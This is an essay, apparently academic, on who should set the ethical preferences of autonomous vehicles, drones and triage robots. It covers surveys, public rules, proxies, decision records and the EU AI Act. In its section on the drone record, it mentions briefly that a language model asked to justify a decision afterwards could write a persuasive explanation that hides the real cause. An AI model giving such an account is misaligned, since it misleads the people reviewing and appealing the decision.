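The philosophers Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2017 that everyone would be safer if the government imposed a single ethics setting on autonomous vehicles. As Bracanović explains in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, their argument relies on the prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice for themselves leaves everyone worse off.

Suppose 1,000 people in a town all walk and ride in cars, and over many years there are ten emergencies, each involving one passenger and five pedestrians. If every car minimises deaths, ten passengers die, and each person's risk is 1%. If every car protects its passenger, 50 pedestrians die, and each person's risk is 5%. Whatever the others do, each person can reduce their own risk by setting their car to protect its passenger, but if everyone does this, everyone faces the 5% risk. Gogoll and Müller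 would therefore require manufacturers to minimise harm to everyone affected.

That instruction still leaves the government with a choice. In one of Contissa and colleagues' examples, going straight gives one pedestrian a 90% chance of dying, while swerving gives each of three other people a 60% chance. Going straight causes 0.9 expected deaths and swerving causes 1.8, so a car that minimises expected deaths goes straight. A car that follows the worst-off rule, as the philosopher Derek Leben has proposed, swerves because the highest risk to any one person is then 60% instead of 90%. Contissa and colleagues find that result counterintuitive. Someone who didn't know which of the four people they would be has a 22.5% chance of dying if the car goes straight and 45% if it swerves.

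### What people approve of and what they would buy

A compulsory setting can also fail if people refuse to buy the cars. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) investigates this through six online surveys of Americans. In one survey of 182 people, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian.

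People answered differently when the car was their own. They imagined riding with a relative and rated how likely they were to buy the car, from 1 to 100. The median was 50 for a car that protects its passengers and 19 for one that minimises deaths. In the last survey, of 393 people, the median was 59 for an unregulated car and 21 for one that the government required to minimise deaths.

Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that a compulsory rule could lead to more deaths by delaying a safer technology. Suppose self-driving cars would prevent 900 deaths a year and the rule would prevent another 10. If the rule put off even 2% of buyers, the number of deaths prevented would fall from 910 to about 892, which is below the 900 prevented without the rule.

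Later studies partly support this. *Towards Developing Socially Compliant Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes research by Joo and Kim in which people trusted passenger-protecting cars more and would pay extra for them. *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* (Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues, 2022) reports a more complicated pattern among 186 people in the UK and 346 in Japan.

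| | UK | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular setting for all cars | Save the most lives (55%) | Save pedestrians (55%) |
| Would choose a car that saves its occupants | 23% | 16% |
| The same, if a young relative often rode in it | 57% | 40% |
| Likely to buy a driverless car, with no setting specified | 74% | 82% |
| Likely to buy if one setting were compulsory | 47% (save occupants) | 60% (save pedestrians) |

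These answers weaken the assumption that most people would choose a selfish setting, at least when they aren't thinking of their families. They also suggest that a setting suited to one country may not suit another.

Takaguchi and colleagues conclude that letting buyers choose a setting would sell the most cars, but they never asked how likely people were to buy a car that offered the choice. The 74% and 82% come from a question people answered before reading about the individual settings, so some of the drop may come from thinking about who would die. Another of their results supports the conclusion better. About 77% of the British and 79% of the Japanese respondents would buy a car under at least one of the three compulsory settings, far more than would buy under any single one.

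Neither study observed anyone buying a car. A commentary on Bonnefon and colleagues' work, also called *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*, objects that the scenarios gave people only partial information. According to *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*, other researchers have suggested that the gap between approving and buying might close if people considered both the passenger's and the pedestrian's point of view. The surveys are good evidence that a compulsory rule could put buyers off, but they don't reliably show how many. They also matter less for robotaxis, whose passengers don't buy the car.

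### Leaving it to the company, or refusing to choose

A company knows what its sensors can detect, can test one policy thoroughly and can correct a mistake in every car at once. This is a strong argument for letting it set the preferences for everyday matters, such as how gently to join a motorway, because no parliament could write rules in enough detail. But the company's customers are the passengers, so it has a commercial reason to put them ahead of pedestrians.

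*All things equal*, a study based on interviews with vehicle experts, says that Mercedes-Benz announced it would prioritise a car's occupants. Its parent company, Daimler, denied this. According to the car website Autohub, Daimler said that its position had been misrepresented, that it had not decided in favour of occupants, and that German law did not permit weighing one life against another. This dispute is a reason to require companies to publish their policies.

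Bracanović would avoid the choice by giving cars no rule for preferring one life to another. He argues that nobody can presume a pedestrian's consent to die so that a passenger can live, and that the same objection applies if the state chooses the victim. A compulsory rule would also take a moral decision away from individuals and might make people afraid in traffic, much as they would fear hospitals that killed one healthy patient to save five others.

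Many people seem to share his reluctance. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* describes research in which people wanted a car to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop, whether or not that led to the best outcome. A car that always does this is still following a policy, though, and its makers can predict that it will sometimes hit five people when it could have hit one. The policy is simple and doesn't pick victims by who they are, but somebody still has to decide whether those advantages are worth the extra deaths.

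For choices that put strangers' lives at risk, I think a public body has the best claim to decide, because pedestrians can vote for a government but can't choose the settings of the cars around them. Germany did this in part with its 2021 Autonomous Driving Act, which Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, credits with taking the worldwide lead. The act puts human life above property and forbids cars to weigh lives by personal characteristics, but doesn't specify whether a car may consider how many people are at risk.

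A public body shouldn't simply adopt the majority's answer to a survey. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* proposes using public preferences as evidence, screening them for bias and testing them against several ethical theories. Visitors to the Moral Machine website preferred saving women over men, and this process would give reason to question that preference.

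Passengers should still control what mainly affects them. An expert interviewed for *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) called safety non-negotiable but also wanted cars to consider comfort, partly because an uneasy passenger might take over at a dangerous moment.

### Settling disputes in advance or on the spot

Autili and colleagues propose letting machines settle ethical disagreements while they run. The best reason to do so is that a setting fixed years ago may reflect the wishes of people who have since moved away, and it won't change when a patient changes her mind.

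Fixing the ethical preferences beforehand makes the machine easier to predict, because a pedestrian at a crossing can't see which settings a passenger has chosen. It also helps ensure equal treatment, since how long a patient waits doesn't depend on how generous the other patients are. Testing is easier too, because a machine with ten settings that each have three positions has 59,049 possible combinations. A computer could simulate them all, but no regulator could carefully review that many results.

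A designer can get some of the benefits of both by fixing the rule and the permitted range before use, then letting people adjust the values within that range. How much to leave open depends mainly on who would suffer from a bad choice, whether anyone could undo it, and how much time there is. On that basis, I would divide the main examples like this:

| Decision | Who should set it | When |
|---|---|---|
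| Whose life a car protects in a crash | Public body | Before use |
| Following distance beyond the safe minimum | Passenger | During the journey |
| Route of a survey drone | Residents, agency and operator, under an independent chair | Each season, with daily checks for lawful plans |
| Order of treatment in an emergency department | Clinicians, under public rules | Before use, though patients may give up their own places |
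| Which of two travellers takes the lift first | The travellers, through their robots | On the spot |

The lift is the best case for negotiation between machines, because a mistake delays somebody by a few minutes and they can take the next lift.

### People who cannot take part

Many of the people a machine affects never get to state a preference. Surveys about buying cars cover potential buyers, who are only some of the people the cars might hit. Researchers can easily consult bystanders as a group by interviewing a random sample of pedestrians, but small children, future residents and birds need someone to represent them.

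The usual solution is a proxy, a person or organisation that states preferences for somebody else. Parents could speak for their children, a planning authority for future residents and an ecologist for the birds. In Boltz and colleagues' design, an adult patient could give up their place in a hospital queue. A proxy shouldn't be free to do the same, because a parent who gave away a sick child's place would be putting the child's health at risk.

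A proxy may also have interests of its own. In the drone example, the conservation agency scores plan W at 9 because W provides the best data about the birds, even though its low passes can scare them off their eggs. The agency is therefore a poor representative for the birds. Suppose an independent ecologist represents them and scores W, X and Y at 2, 6 and 7. The totals become 21 for W, 23 for X and 22 for Y, so X replaces W as the highest-scoring plan.

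This also shows how much power comes with appointing proxies. An operator who wanted W could invite a tourist board to speak for future birdwatchers, who might enjoy the pictures. Nobody can ask the birds or the future birdwatchers whether their proxies got the scores right, and neither group can dismiss a bad proxy. If proxies for absent groups had full votes, people would have a reason to invent more such groups.

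It would be safer if proxies supplied evidence as well as scores. For example, an ecologist can count how many birds leave their nests during a low pass, and other ecologists can check the count. Someone independent of the operator should appoint the proxies before anyone knows the scores. The best protection for future residents may be to avoid decisions they can't reverse. An operator could, for instance, delete old footage of gardens and let every flight agreement expire after a year so that newcomers can take part in the next one.

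### A record for the drone

To challenge a machine's decision effectively, people need to know which limits ruled out options, whose preferences counted, which options lost and which rule determined the winner. The following invented record covers one day's flight, using the parties' scores and the Nash product.

| Entry | Drone's record for 12 May |
|---|---|
| Decision | Fly plan X at 07:00 |
| Limits applied | Airspace map updated at 06:30; plan Z removed because it crosses restricted airspace |
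| Preferences used | Residents: W 1, X 4, Y 5. Agency: W 9, X 7, Y 5. Operator: W 9, X 6, Y 5 |
| Source of preferences | Independent survey of 40 households in March; signed statements from the agency and operator |
| People and animals not asked | Children (parents answered for them); visitors (nobody answered); birds (an ecologist reported on nests) |
| Rule | Highest Nash product; the fallback is no flight, which every party scored at 0 |
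| Who adopted the rule | All three parties, on 20 March, before seeing the scores |
| Results | X 168, Y 125, W 81 |
| Margin | X still wins if any single score changes by one point |
| Appeals | To the parish council's independent reviewer, within 30 days |

A resident could use this record to show that the map was out of date or that the software had multiplied the scores wrongly. She could also point out that the survey had missed the houses closest to the flight path. If including those houses lowered the residents' score for X to 2, X's product would fall to 84, and the drone should fly Y instead. In each case, the reviewer can correct the error and run the same rule again.

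The reviewer should send an objection to the Nash product itself back to the parties who adopted that rule, because the software applied it as instructed. The reviewer should also consider whether the people objecting had a fair chance to take part in choosing it.

If people can veto options, the record should include their vetoes too. Dong and colleagues require that a procedure can always identify the group whose objections excluded an option, and call this "a minimal form of accountability". In a small village, however, publishing the names could start a feud. The operator could publish only the group's scores and let the reviewer see the individual answers. Memon and colleagues' robots delete their offers after negotiating, which protects privacy but leaves a user with nothing to challenge. A reasonable compromise would be for the system to keep a sealed copy that only a reviewer could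 open, and delete it after the time for appeals had passed.

The explanation should come from the record, not from a language model asked afterwards to justify plan X. A model could write a persuasive paragraph about the village's privacy even if the real cause was an error in the map.

Boltz and colleagues propose a neutral auditor, such as a hospital ethics committee or a body authorised by the state, to check that the system follows the law and works as its designers say. They would also let users see outcomes and explanations, and intervene, through the software that represents them. Residents without this software need another way to complain, such as a phone number on the side of the drone.

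A successful appeal also has to lead to a remedy. The operator can delete the footage and rerun the decision with corrected data, although it can't undo the flight. If a complaint raises a serious risk, the drone should stay on the ground until the reviewer has examined the complaint.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires some of these safeguards for systems it classes as high-risk, including those used for emergency patient triage. A hospital in the EU that used a robot like Boltz and colleagues' would therefore probably have the following duties.

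| Safeguard | Articles | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | 12, 19 and 26 | The system automatically records events that help people detect risks and monitor its operation; the maker and the hospital keep the logs they control for at least six months |
| Human oversight | 14 and 26 | Trained people can understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it |
| Fundamental-rights assessment | 27 | Before first use, public bodies and some private organisations describe who may be affected, the likely harms, the oversight and the arrangements for complaints |
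| Explanation | 86 | People whom a decision significantly harms can ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were |

The duties on logging, oversight and assessment were originally due to apply to triage systems from August 2026. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems the Act lists by use, including triage systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

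Most of these duties don't apply directly to self-driving cars or to drones covered by EU aviation law. Separate legislation on vehicles and aircraft covers them instead, and lawmakers must bring that legislation into line with the Act's requirements. A resident under the flight path therefore can't rely on the Act for an explanation of plan X.

Even for a hospital, the Act requires less than the drone's record contains. The hospital's rights assessment must identify the groups the system may affect, including people who never use the robot, but the hospital doesn't have to ask them what they want. The articles on logging don't specifically mention preferences or decision rules. A log might therefore show that a patient moved from third to fifth in the queue, but not that the system had acted on someone else's preferences. The patient could ask for an explanation under Article 86, but the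 hospital could give a reliable one only if it had chosen to record the reason.
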